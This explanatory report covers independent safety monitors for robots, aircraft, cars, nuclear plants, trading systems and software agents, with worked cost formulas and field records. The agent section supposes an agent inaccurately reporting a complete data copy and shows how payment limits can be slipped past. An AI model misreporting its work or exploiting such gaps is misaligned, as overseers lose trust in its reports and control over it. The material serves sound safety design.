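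This danger has arisen in practice. In a 2024 recall filing, Cruise describes an official investigation that began with three reports of rear-end collisions. In each case, a Cruise car had braked hard in response to another road user approaching quickly from behind.

An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so its fallback may need to work for many minutes. Auto GCAS, the ground-avoidance system described earlier, flies its recovery manoeuvre only until the aircraft is clear of the ground, and then a pilot or another controller has to continue the flight. If the main controller has failed permanently, the fallback needs enough working sensors, power and control to reach a runway.

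A walking robot can fall over if its motors switch off. A rough model is a stiff pole with its weight concentrated 0.9 metres above the floor and no motor to balance it. If the pole starts at a lean of 2 degrees, it reaches 30 degrees in about one second. An emergency stop that cuts the power is sensible for a robot arm bolted to the floor, but on a walking robot it could drop a heavy machine on the person it was meant to protect.

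*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that no response is safe for every robot. Stopping may be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. The robot may instead have to steady itself, back away, put down its load or reduce the force it applies. It needs to keep enough power in reserve to do this, so a robot with a nearly empty battery may have to refuse a task it could otherwise complete.

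The survey proposes six levels for grading how far the available evidence justifies trusting a robot. At the fourth, a robot may still rely on a person to take over in time. At the fifth, it must handle a defined set of failures without immediate human help, and the loss of a learned component must not disable its local protection. The levels aren't a certification scheme, and the survey leaves numerical limits and acceptable risk to each field's standards. For a walking robot, those standards would have to specify a safe way to stop as well as a deadline for stopping.

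### When is it too late to intervene?

Accidents show that a monitor can intervene too late or unnecessarily. A simulation can also show what would have happened with a different response, which one accident can't. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) repeatedly saved the complete state of a simulated robot arm and its learned controller during each run, then restarted the robot from these saved states to try different responses. They made 128,340 restarts from 1,562 original runs, using two controllers, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

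The controller continued immediately after some restarts, but after others the robot first followed a fixed recovery script. It froze, lowered and released any object it was holding, pulled back, waited briefly, and returned control to the network. The researchers called a saved state recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the response had at least a 50% chance of completing the task in the remaining time.

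In the main test, OpenVLA-OFT had failed 66 times on a varied set of tasks. Only 14 of these failures had a saved state from which the controller could recover by continuing. With the recovery script also available, the number rose to 34. In the other 32 failures, neither response led to recovery from any saved state.

Continuing could rescue a failed run because the researchers added small random changes to the arm's movements after each restart, so a second attempt could turn out differently. When they replayed 61 of the failures without these changes, continuing never succeeded, but the script could still recover 31 of them.

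The last chance to intervene often came early. Among the 14 failures that were recoverable by continuing, the median last recoverable state was at step 44 of a possible 220. When the robot later dropped an object, this state typically came 34 steps before the drop, so a monitor that waited for the drop would usually have been too late for continuing to work. With the script as the fallback, the median was step 64, so the time available to intervene depends on the fallback as well as the failure.

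The script didn't always help. With π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable whether the controller continued or the script took over. With two deliberately weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures, from 50 to 43 out of 51 in one and from 51 to 41 out of 87 in the other. A fallback can interrupt a controller that would have recovered by itself.

### How many false alarms can a monitor afford?

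Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when it is worth stopping a run and starting again. Their unit was one reset, which means returning the robot and its objects to their starting positions. The time for a typical successful run counted as 0.1 resets. Every failed run in the study ended because the robot ran out of time, which counted as about 0.23 resets.

A failed run needs a reset whether or not a monitor stops it early, so a correct alarm saves only the time the robot would have wasted. A false alarm wastes much more because it causes an unnecessary reset and makes the robot repeat the whole task.

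To write this as a formula, let p be the share of runs that fail and d the share of those failures that the monitor catches. A failed run lasts T steps, the alarm comes at step t, and each step costs c. The average saving per run is p × d × c(T − t). If f is the share of successful runs that the monitor interrupts and K is the cost of one such interruption, the average loss per run is (1 − p) × f × K. The monitor breaks even when the two are equal, which gives

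f = p/(1 − p) × d × c(T − t)/K

K is the cost of the reset plus the expected cost of completing the task from the start, minus the cost of the time the interrupted run would still have needed. For OpenVLA-OFT, K is 1 + 0.30 − 0.06 = 1.24.

The next table applies the formula to 100 runs, about 14 of which fail. The ideal detector identifies every failure at the first step. The real monitor raises an alarm when the robot's hand has barely moved for some time.

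| Per 100 runs | Ideal detector | Real monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Saving per failure caught | 0.23 resets | 0.09 resets |
| Total saving | 3.1 resets | 1.1 resets |
| False alarms it can afford | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| The same, as a share of successful runs | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Actual false alarms | 0 by assumption | 6.3 |

Even the ideal detector could raise very few false alarms before their harm outweighed the benefit of its correct alarms. Each false alarm did more than five times as much harm as a correct alarm did good, and successful runs were about six times as common as failures. The highest tolerable false-alarm rate depends on when the false alarms occur. The reported range is 2.8 to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 to 2.4% for π0.5, which failed less often.

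The real monitor caught 88% of the failures, and about two-thirds of its alarms were correct. Resetting the robot at every alarm still took about 0.08 more resets per completed task than ignoring the monitor. None of the four types of monitor the researchers tested, including this one, clearly reduced resets per completed task in the two main tests, even though they passed 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual measures of detection and timing.

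When the same alarms triggered the recovery script, a milder response than a reset, their extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Monitors were also more useful when failures were common. On a weakened controller that failed in 34% of runs, one learned monitor reduced costs slightly.

None of these monitors was independent in the sense used here, because they relied on the robot's own position data, its commands or the network's internal activations. The costs included only time and resets, because no failure in the simulation injured anyone or broke anything.

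Including such harm would change the limit greatly. Suppose each failure also caused damage worth one reset, and an immediate alarm prevented it. The ideal detector's limit on false alarms would then rise to about 14% of successful runs, or about 57% if the damage were worth ten resets. The 2.0 to 3.3% limit therefore shouldn't be used for a monitor that protects people. The formula still applies, but engineers have to use figures for their own system, including any harm that the response itself could do.

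### A rule for choosing the response

The same comparison of costs can help engineers decide how much authority to give a monitor. For each possible response to an alarm, they can estimate

net benefit = q × r × L − K

- q is the probability that the alarm is correct.
- r is the probability that the response prevents the harm in the time left.
- L is the cost of the harm if nobody intervenes.
- K is now the cost of the response itself, including any new danger it creates.

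The monitor should use the response with the highest net benefit. If none is above zero, it should only record the event.

The next table applies this rule to the warehouse vehicle. As before, a collision costs €50,000 and an unnecessary stop costs €20. An alert costs €1 and has a 1% chance of preventing the collision. Slowing down costs €5 and has a 60% chance, and stopping has a 99% chance. The last three columns give the net benefit for different values of q.

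| Response | q = 0.01% | q = 0.03% | q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Alert a person | −€0.95 | −€0.85 | −€0.50 |
| Slow down | −€2.00 | €4.00 | €25.00 |
| Stop | −€15.05 | −€5.15 | €29.50 |

As the alarm becomes more likely to be correct, the best response changes from recording to slowing down to stopping. An alert is never the best choice here because a person can rarely respond in time. If the vehicle were farther from the pallet, r would be higher for an alert, and asking a person might be worthwhile.

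Stopping this vehicle is worthwhile even when 999 out of 1,000 alarms are false, but only because a stop costs so little. If the danger created by stopping cost €5,000 on average, as it might for a lorry in fast traffic, at least 10% of the alarms would have to be correct to justify stopping.

The value of q depends on how common failures are as well as on the monitor. If one check in 10,000 happens during a failure, and the monitor catches every failure but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other checks, only about 1% of its alarms are correct. A 1% chance of a real failure is enough to justify stopping the warehouse vehicle but not the lorry.

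How much evidence a monitor needs before acting should also depend on whether the response can be undone. A vehicle that slows down can speed up again a moment later, so the monitor can slow it on weak evidence and use the extra time to take more measurements. An irreversible response, such as dropping a load, should require stronger evidence, preferably from a second sensor that doesn't share the first one's faults. Letting a machine move again after a collision should require the same stronger evidence.

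Engineers should make these estimates before the system starts work, because a simple monitor can't make them during an emergency. The estimates will be rough, and putting a price on an injury is controversial. When a person could be hurt and stopping is safe, engineers can skip the calculation and require a stop whenever the condition is violated. If every response is about as dangerous as the failure, giving the monitor more authority won't help. The operator then has to reduce the danger in advance, for example by lowering the speed, keeping people farther away or not giving the task to the AI system.

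## How well do such monitors work in service?

Simple monitors have a good record supervising people or conventional controllers. Fighter aircraft, factories and power stations have relied on them for years. But monitors that supervise AI have hardly any published record outside simulations and laboratory machines such as the rover and delivery robot described earlier.

A monitor's record with human pilots or drivers applies only partly to AI. A monitor that measures the distance to the ground does so equally well whether a person or an AI is flying. But a neural network may get into danger more often than a pilot, or in ways that no pilot would, so the share of failures caught and the number of false alarms could both change. Simulations can put an AI in thousands of dangerous situations, but only those that researchers or their software can generate.

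### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Auto GCAS, the ground-avoidance system that supervises human pilots, has one of the best-documented records of any monitor that can take control of a machine. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths occur when a pilot flies into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or has lost consciousness during hard manoeuvres.

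The US Air Force first tried six different warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour didn't change. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and pilots who received warnings too early ignored them or switched the systems off.

Auto GCAS acts instead of only warning:

- Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of ground elevations.
- In flight, the system locates the aircraft on this map using GPS and inertial navigation, which works out position from measured accelerations and rotations. It reduces the terrain ahead to a profile of the highest points.
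- It constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
- If that path would touch the profile, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. Then it returns control to the pilot.

The trigger depends on the time left, not on a fixed height. A simple calculation shows why. If an aircraft dives at an angle θ and a constant speed v, a 5 g pull-up loses a height of

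(v²/g) × ln((5 − cos θ)/4)

where g is 9.81 m/s². The table applies this at 200 metres per second and adds the height lost during half a second of waiting. It ignores the roll, the time the aircraft needs to build up to 5 g, and any safety margin.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in half a second | Height at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 134 m | 50 m | 184 m |
| 60° | 480 m | 87 m | 567 m |

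A fixed trigger at 184 metres would be much too late for the steep dive, while one at 567 metres would interrupt the shallow dive with more than four seconds to spare. The programme office for another fighter, the F-22, nevertheless kept the automatic recovery but replaced the terrain scan with a simpler preset altitude.

Engineers asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit, to learn how early Auto GCAS could start a recovery without annoying them. The pilots also rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). Most didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. Engineers designed Auto GCAS to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, so an alert pilot will normally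 have pulled up already.

The designers' priorities for the system were, in order, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid a collision. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide to open-source versions for other aircraft, explains that the system therefore switches itself off if it can't verify the readings from its orientation sensors, because a recovery based on a wrong reading could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. A warehouse scanner that can't verify its readings should instead stop the vehicle, since standing still is safe.

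Auto GCAS has no separate sensing as defined earlier. On later F-16s it is purely a software update and uses the aircraft's own navigation data. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* describes how a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared during a night mission in January 2026, after its pilot reported a mission computer fault that prevented him from seeing his flight path or determining his altitude. The aircraft did not yet have Auto GCAS. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warns against blaming the accident on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from the mission computer and can't work if that computer fails. On his account, one fault could deprive the pilot of flight information and disable the monitor at the same time.

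### How many aircraft has it saved?

The latest official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The manufacturer's count, in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts are undated. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) describes continuing work to expand and upgrade the system but gives no new total.

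A confirmed save is a judgement about what would have happened without the system. That judgement is easy if the pilot was unconscious. It is harder in the first case, where the pilot helped with the recovery and pulled 7 g, more than the system's 5 g. He might have pulled up without help, but Auto GCAS acts so late that this seems unlikely.

The Air Force Research Laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such accidents. According to Lyons and colleagues, this figure was a design target based on past accidents, so it is an estimate of what the system would have done, not a success rate measured in service. To measure that rate, the Air Force would need to publish both the saves and the accidents that equipped aircraft still had.

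The Air Force doesn't appear to have published how often Auto GCAS takes control when the pilot doesn't need help. Edwards Air Force Base reports that, after 2010, engineers adjusted the predicted path, the recovery and the altitude margins, partly to reduce these unneeded activations. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms was the main reason they trusted the system. Test pilots who know a system well are likely to view it more favourably than other pilots would, but false alarms still matter because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and a monitor that irritates its users may be off when they need it.

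Pilots can also trust such a system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system to save them may fly more aggressively. A warning display, which shows two arrows moving together as the system gets closer to triggering, could even help a pilot fly closer to the ground. Operators of AI systems could make the same mistake by running a vehicle faster because it has a monitor.

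A second monitor can conflict with the first. An aircraft that pulls up to avoid the ground might hit another aircraft, so the developers of a companion system for mid-air collisions gave it nine possible manoeuvres. They then had to combine the two systems and decide which command takes priority. A robot with separate monitors for people, obstacles and balance would also need rules for which command takes priority.

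### AI pilots on the X-62A

In a US military research programme called ACE, neural networks flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. These flights provide evidence about AI in a real aircraft, but the main safeguard was the safety pilots on board. According to Edwards Air Force Base, they could disengage the AI independently and never had to during the dogfights.

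The programme approached the dogfights gradually. The AI first learned by flying simulated fights against itself and other opponents. A programme official put the number of runs in the billions. Starting in late 2022, the AI flew 21 real missions without dogfights, with two pilots aboard who switched between versions of it to compare them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the pilots never had to take control from the AI.

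The team also trained the AI to obey safety rules and tested whether it did. The rules included limits on how the aircraft may fly, avoidance of the ground and other aircraft, and rules for combat training (DefenseScoop, 2024). This training and testing is useful but doesn't provide an independent monitor, because the same network that makes a mistake is supposed to follow the rules.

The safety pilots never had to take over, which is good news about the AI but doesn't show whether a pilot would act in time. Close to the ground or another aircraft, a pilot might have as little time as in the accidents that Auto GCAS is designed to prevent.

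### Automatic emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking is a much more common monitor that can intervene. It watches the road with a camera, radar or both, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond to an imminent collision. Its field record is therefore about how well it works with human drivers.

One of the largest studies comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US road-safety agency share data. Its 2025 report covered about 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. The carmakers identified which vehicles had the system, and analysts matched them to police crash reports.

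Because some vehicles are driven more than others, the analysts adjusted for how much the cars were on the road. They estimated this from crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, since a car's own emergency braking does little to prevent those. Suppose cars without the system hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and are hit from behind 1,000 times. If cars with the system hit the vehicle ahead 510 times for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, the system has reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49%.

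In the study, automatic braking was associated with an overall crash reduction of about half, rising from 46% in the oldest models to 52% in the newest. The reduction was only about 9% for crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so newer cars and their drivers may differ in other ways, but a reduction of about half across so many vehicles is strong evidence that automatic braking works.

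The police reports don't show how often cars brake for no reason, since most false activations don't cause a crash. Complaints give a rough idea of the rate. In 2022, the US road-safety agency opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of unexpected emergency braking, or about one for every 6,100 vehicles. The true rate could be much higher because many drivers never complain, or somewhat lower because some may misjudge the cause.

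Many emergency-braking systems also use neural networks to recognise vehicles and people. In a self-driving car, such a system might use the same camera as the network it monitors, or have training data with the same weaknesses. A human driver does not share the braking system's camera or training data. The 49% figure is therefore good evidence for giving a monitor authority over the brakes, but only weak evidence of how well a simple, independent monitor would catch a neural network's mistakes.

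### Laser scanners on industrial vehicles

The warehouse vehicle's safety scanner, by contrast, meets the full definition of an independent monitor. Industrial vehicles used such scanners long before neural networks steered them, so most operating experience with the scanners comes from vehicles with conventional navigation.

A typical safety scanner applies a distance rule to its laser measurements and also checks the measurements themselves. It stops the vehicle if the scanner's window becomes too dirty, and it sends the stop signal over two channels so that one broken wire can't block it. Many vehicles also measure wheel speed and switch the scanner to a larger zone at higher speeds. The scanner then depends on the speed measurement. If the measured speed is walking pace but the vehicle is travelling at 2 metres per second, the scanner may watch a zone too short for the vehicle to stop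 in.

Manufacturers commonly design these scanners to performance level d in the machinery standards, which allows between one dangerous hardware failure in a million hours and one in ten million. A company that runs 1,000 vehicles for 5,000 hours each a year should expect between 0.5 and 5 such failures a year. A failure injures someone only if a person or obstacle appears before the company discovers the failure.

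This figure is calculated from the failure rates of parts. It doesn't account for loads that overhang the flat zone, surfaces that deflect the laser, or a zone drawn too small. Engineers would also need counts of those events to measure how much the scanner reduces accidents in practice, and manufacturers rarely publish them.

### Protection systems in nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor has a control system for normal operation and a separate protection system that can shut it down. The protection system measures quantities such as pressure, temperature and the number of neutrons. If one passes a limit, the system cuts the power that holds the control rods up, and the rods fall into the reactor and stop the chain reaction.

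Many plants use four measurement channels and shut down if any two indicate danger, so one faulty channel can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. If each channel misses a hazard once in 100 occasions, and the misses are independent, three or more channels miss the same hazard about four times in a million.

Shared faults undermine this calculation. In February 1983, the protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey signaled a shutdown, but both breakers that should have cut the power stayed closed. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators later found that both breakers had also failed to respond to an automatic signal three days earlier. That failure had gone unnoticed because an operator pressed the manual button at almost the same time as the signal.

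With software, the shared fault can be a programming mistake in every identical copy. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of operating experience that describes this as the main common-cause concern for digital equipment in nuclear plants. The established defence is to use different designs, as in the two protection systems at Sizewell B. All of this experience is with conventional control, not AI.

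### What do nuclear and aviation regulators expect?

Regulators have begun to consider where AI could fit into such designs. Grosvenor and colleagues summarise their positions from 2024 to 2026 as follows:

- In 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assessed gaps in its rules for AI. It expected models based on physics, not learned models, in roles that matter for safety. Its concerns included rare inputs, conditions that differ from the training data, and the lack of a reliable way to check whether an output is right.
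- In 2026, the NRC proposed a rule for microreactors that anticipates autonomous operation.
- In papers from 2024 and 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described how developers could assure the safety of learned components. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its own roadmap in 2024. Grosvenor and colleagues read both agencies as placing a learned component behind an independently designed monitor, with hard limits and human supervision.
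- In September 2026, the FAA began using AI in an airspace management system but left air traffic controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

These documents support independent monitoring, but less firmly than Grosvenor and colleagues suggest when they open their summary by claiming that guidance in these fields now requires it. A concept paper or a roadmap doesn't bind anyone, and a proposed rule can change before it takes effect. They acknowledge later that the sources differ in status and don't form a single set of certification rules. They also work for MSBAI, which develops a system of this kind, so they have an interest in interpreting the guidance as a requirement.

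Independent monitoring still makes sense because a regulator can examine a fixed pressure limit and its sensors in detail, whereas nobody can examine every situation that a neural network might face. If the limit and the response it triggers protect the plant whatever the network does, the regulator can concentrate on them. This approach helps less where no simple limit captures the hazard, as when an AI misreads a hand signal.

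### Testing a monitor with injected faults

Because real failures are too rare and dangerous to wait for, engineers cause failures on purpose and check whether the monitor responds in time. For the warehouse vehicle, they could delete the pallet from the network's map, freeze the camera image, delay the network's output, or cut the power to its computer. They should also cause faults in the monitor itself by covering the scanner's window, tilting the scanner, or supplying a wrong wheel speed.

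Ferreira and colleagues point out that a monitor may do well with one type of threat and badly with another, so engineers should test every type that their safety analysis identifies. These types include objects that the network never learned, bad weather or damaged sensors, familiar objects in unusual positions (such as an overturned lorry), and deliberate attacks. They also argue for testing whether a monitor catches wrong outputs as well as unusual inputs, because a network can handle an unusual image correctly and misread an ordinary one.

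A monitor's average detection rate over injected faults can mislead if the mix of faults is different in service. Suppose engineers inject 900 power cuts and 100 shiny pallets, and the monitor detects all the power cuts but only half the pallets. It has detected 95% of the injected faults, but if power cuts and shiny pallets cause equal numbers of failures in the warehouse, it will detect only 75% of those failures. Engineers should report the detection rate for each type of fault separately and, if they know how often each type occurs in service, weight the average accordingly.

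### Periodic checks for hidden failures

A monitor can pass all its tests and break a month later. Since it normally does nothing, the failure may go unnoticed, as happened at Salem. Regular checks limit how long such a failure can last.

If hidden failures occur at a rate λ and engineers check the monitor at intervals T, a failure lasts half an interval on average before a check reveals it. When failures are rare, the probability that the monitor is broken at a random moment is therefore about

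λT/2

Suppose the scanner suffers one hidden failure every 50,000 hours. Checking it every 16 hours instead of every 1,000 cuts the share of time it is broken from 1% to 0.016%. In a simple check, the vehicle could drive slowly towards a soft test block at the start of each day and have to stop before touching it. This tests the scanner, the wiring and the brakes together.

A check rarely finds every failure. A block on the left of the aisle won't reveal that the scanner no longer detects objects on the right. Suppose the daily check misses one in ten hidden failures, and only an overhaul every 20,000 hours finds those. These missed failures occur once in 500,000 hours but last 10,000 hours on average, so they alone leave the scanner broken 2% of the time. Moving the block to a different place each day would help far more than checking twice a day.

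### How many successful tests are enough?

Suppose a monitor misses a share p of the failures it should detect. If the tests are independent and representative of those failures, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can reject any value of p for which this probability is below 5%. The limit is the value that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a monitor has no misses in n tests, its miss rate p is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n for small p. To support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a miss, and for 1 in a million they need about 3 million.

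Misses increase the number quickly:

| Misses in the tests | Tests needed to support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

Engineers have to choose the number of tests in advance. If they keep adding tests until the result looks good, the true confidence is lower than 95%. If they change the monitor after a miss, the earlier successes belong to a different monitor, so strictly they have to restart the count.

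The hardest condition to meet is that the tests be independent. According to Air Combat Command, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights during its development without a failure. If each recovery were an independent test, these results would support an upper limit of about 0.18% on the failure rate. But each flight had 16 recoveries on average, all with the same aircraft and probably often over the same terrain, so a fault in that day's map or navigation data could affect all of them. For faults of that kind, it is better to count flights than recoveries, which raises the limit to about 2.9%. Test pilots also chose the dives, so the result may not apply when the pilot is unconscious and the aircraft is in an unusual position.

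By the same rule, the X-62A's 21 early missions without a takeover prove little, because the true takeover rate could still be as high as 13% of flights.

Repeating a test adds little if the conditions stay the same. Driving towards each of ten pallets 300 times gives 3,000 results but tests only ten kinds of wrapping. For the warehouse vehicle, engineers should vary the pallets, floors, light, dust and approach angles in the proportions the vehicle will meet.

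### Long runs for false alarms

Engineers have to measure false alarms in ordinary operation rather than with injected faults. They can run the monitor for weeks on a working vehicle and record when it would have braked, while another safeguard protects the people nearby. The 3/n rule also applies when n is hours of operation, so if there are no false alarms in 3,000 hours, the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence.

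A monitor will usually raise some false alarms. If it raises 12 in 600 hours, the best estimate is one every 50 hours, but the data are consistent with anything from about one every 29 hours to one every 97. This calculation assumes that the alarms are independent. If eight of them came from one dusty afternoon, a longer run at several sites and in several seasons would be more useful than a precise calculation from this one.

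### The missing field data

None of the field records described here includes counts of both misses and false alarms for a simple, independent monitor that supervised a learned controller for years. Auto GCAS has a count of saves but supervises human pilots, and emergency braking systems often have learned parts. Industrial scanners now protect some vehicles that use neural networks, but their makers and operators seldom publish how often the network was at fault when the scanner stopped the vehicle.

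A useful record would include the hours of operation, how many times the network failed dangerously, how many of those failures the monitor caught in time, and how many unnecessary stops the monitor caused. It would also identify the network's version, because retraining can change which failures remain.

Warehouse operators could collect much of this data with equipment they already have. Whenever the scanner stops the vehicle, the vehicle could log the network's map from that moment. If the map showed free floor where the scanner measured an object, an engineer could check the camera images to see whether the network had missed a pallet or the scanner had reacted to dust. Objects that both the network and the scanner missed would not appear in this log, so the operator would also have to record collisions and near misses, and occasionally have people check a random sample of ordinary trips.

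## Can software agents and language models be monitored this way?

An independent monitor can watch a software agent if the agent's work changes a record that the agent doesn't control, such as a bank balance. A software agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by running programs, editing files or calling online services. A language model that only answers questions often changes no such record, so a simple monitor has little to measure.

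### Separate sensing for software

The warehouse scanner measures the distance to a pallet regardless of the neural network's output. But an agent that works in a database has no physical scene for a second sensor to measure. The nearest equivalent is a record that the agent does not write and cannot alter.

Suppose a company asks an agent to copy 40,000 customer records to a new database. The agent reports that it has copied them all, but a monitor with its own read-only access to the new database counts only 39,100 rows. The agent may have overlooked an error message when one batch failed. Its report would look the same if the copy had succeeded, so a monitor that reads only the report can't detect the missing records.

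| Record | Who writes it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | The agent | What the agent claims to have done | Anything the agent overlooked or got wrong |
| Operating-system events | The operating system | Which programs ran and which files they opened | Whether the changes were right |
| Network traffic | A separate device on the network | Where data went and how much | The content, if the data is encrypted |
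| State of the database | The database software | What the data looks like now | Why it changed |
| Account balance | The bank | How much money moved | Whether the company owed it |

Whether these records are separate depends on the agent's permissions. An agent with administrator rights could delete the operating system's event log or switch off the program that keeps it, even by accident. Engineers can protect the log by immediately copying each event to another computer where the agent has no account. If events stop arriving, the gap signals trouble, as missing readings do when a GPU drops out.

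One advantage of software over vehicles is that an agent can often reach a bank or a database only through a single interface, where a monitor can check every action before it takes effect. The monitor then doesn't have to work within a time budget. This works only if the agent has no other means of access, such as a password that someone left in a file.

### Three checks on a payment agent

Imagine an agent that pays a company's invoices. It reads them in e-mails, decides which to pay, sends instructions to the bank and notes each payment in the company's ledger. The company adds three checks, and the agent can't change any of them:

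- The bank rejects any single payment above €2,000.
- The bank rejects any payment that would bring the total for the past 60 minutes above €10,000.
- Every 15 minutes, a separate program compares the ledger with the bank's list of payments and reports any difference to an accountant. This is called reconciliation.

The two limits block payments. Reconciliation only reports, because the money has already left the account when the difference appears.

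| Error | Payment limit | Hourly limit | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads €1,850.00 as €185,000 | Blocks it | Not needed | Not needed |
| The agent gets stuck and keeps paying the same €1,500 invoice | Passes | Blocks the seventh payment | Reports the extra payments if the ledger shows only one |
| The agent pays a €900 invoice twice but records it once | Passes | Passes | Reports a difference of €900 |
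| The agent pays a fake €1,800 invoice and records it correctly | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last error passes all three checks even though each works as designed. The payment is below both limits and the ledger matches the bank's record, but neither record shows whether the company owed the money.

A fourth rule could compare each invoice with a purchase order that a person has approved and with the warehouse's record of deliveries. This would stop the fake invoice, because nobody ordered or received the goods. It wouldn't stop the agent from paying a genuine invoice three weeks early when the company needs the cash for wages. To catch that, the monitor would have to assess the company's finances, which is part of the agent's task.

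The hourly limit can also fail because of how it counts payments. If the count resets on the hour, the agent can pay out €10,000 at 9:59 and another €10,000 at 10:00. If the limit counts payments only when the bank completes them, and that takes ten minutes, the agent can send any number of payments in the meantime. Even a well-designed hourly limit only slows a loss. An agent that pays fake invoices for eight hours could send €80,000 without exceeding it, so the company might want a daily limit too.

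### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial firms have used checks like these for years because trading programs can lose money faster than people can react. The best-known failure happened at Knight Capital, an American broker, on 1 August 2012. An ordinary programming and installation error caused it, and no AI was involved. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, later published its findings.

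According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Years earlier, Knight had stopped using one of its functions but left the code in place. In 2005, engineers moved the counter this function used to detect when an order was complete, and they did not retest the function. In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the switch that had turned on the old function.

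| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new software in stages, but a technician misses one of eight servers |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system begins sending e-mails that mention an error, 97 of them before the market opens |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and senior staff see large positions building up in one account |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while the program keeps trading |
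| In one attempt at a fix | Staff remove the new software from the other seven servers, which activates the old function there too |

The program sent millions of orders to the market while processing 212 customer orders, and made about 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

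The failure did have a precursor. The installation error that caused it also generated e-mails an hour and a half before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight also had a monitor, which displayed the firm's positions after each trade. It raised no automatic alarms, didn't show the limits, couldn't stop orders, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it.

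Knight's unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, an average increase of about $2.5 million per second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in the first second. If an alarm had sounded after five seconds and staff had stopped the program a minute later, the positions would have reached about $160 million. If losses had been proportional to the positions, Knight would have lost about $11 million. These estimates are rough, because the positions probably grew more slowly at first, when only one server was faulty, than after staff tried to fix the problem.

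An automatic block could have limited the loss much further. The SEC gives the example of comparing the orders that leave the program with those that enter it. A program that splits up an order for 1,000 shares should never buy more than 1,000, in any market conditions. Another part of Knight's software had detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the trading program.

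A US rule already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but the review hadn't considered what would happen if this program malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### The EU's rules for trading algorithms

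The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to have several layers of control, some of which block orders before they reach the market. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages a program sends. They must count every order towards these limits as soon as they send it, which avoids the ten-minute gap in the payment example. They must also limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches that limit, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it on again.

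Other controls require both the trader in charge of the program and a risk-control function to monitor trading in real time. The risk-control function doesn't report to the trader and can challenge them. Both parties' systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. The parallel EU rules for trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, explain that alerts must come this quickly to be effective.

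This independence is between people, so a risk controller who doesn't answer to the trader may still be looking at the same faulty data. The European Commission addresses this by separately requiring firms to compare their own trading logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and other outside parties, in real time if those parties supply their data in real time. This is the closest these rules come to separate sensing.

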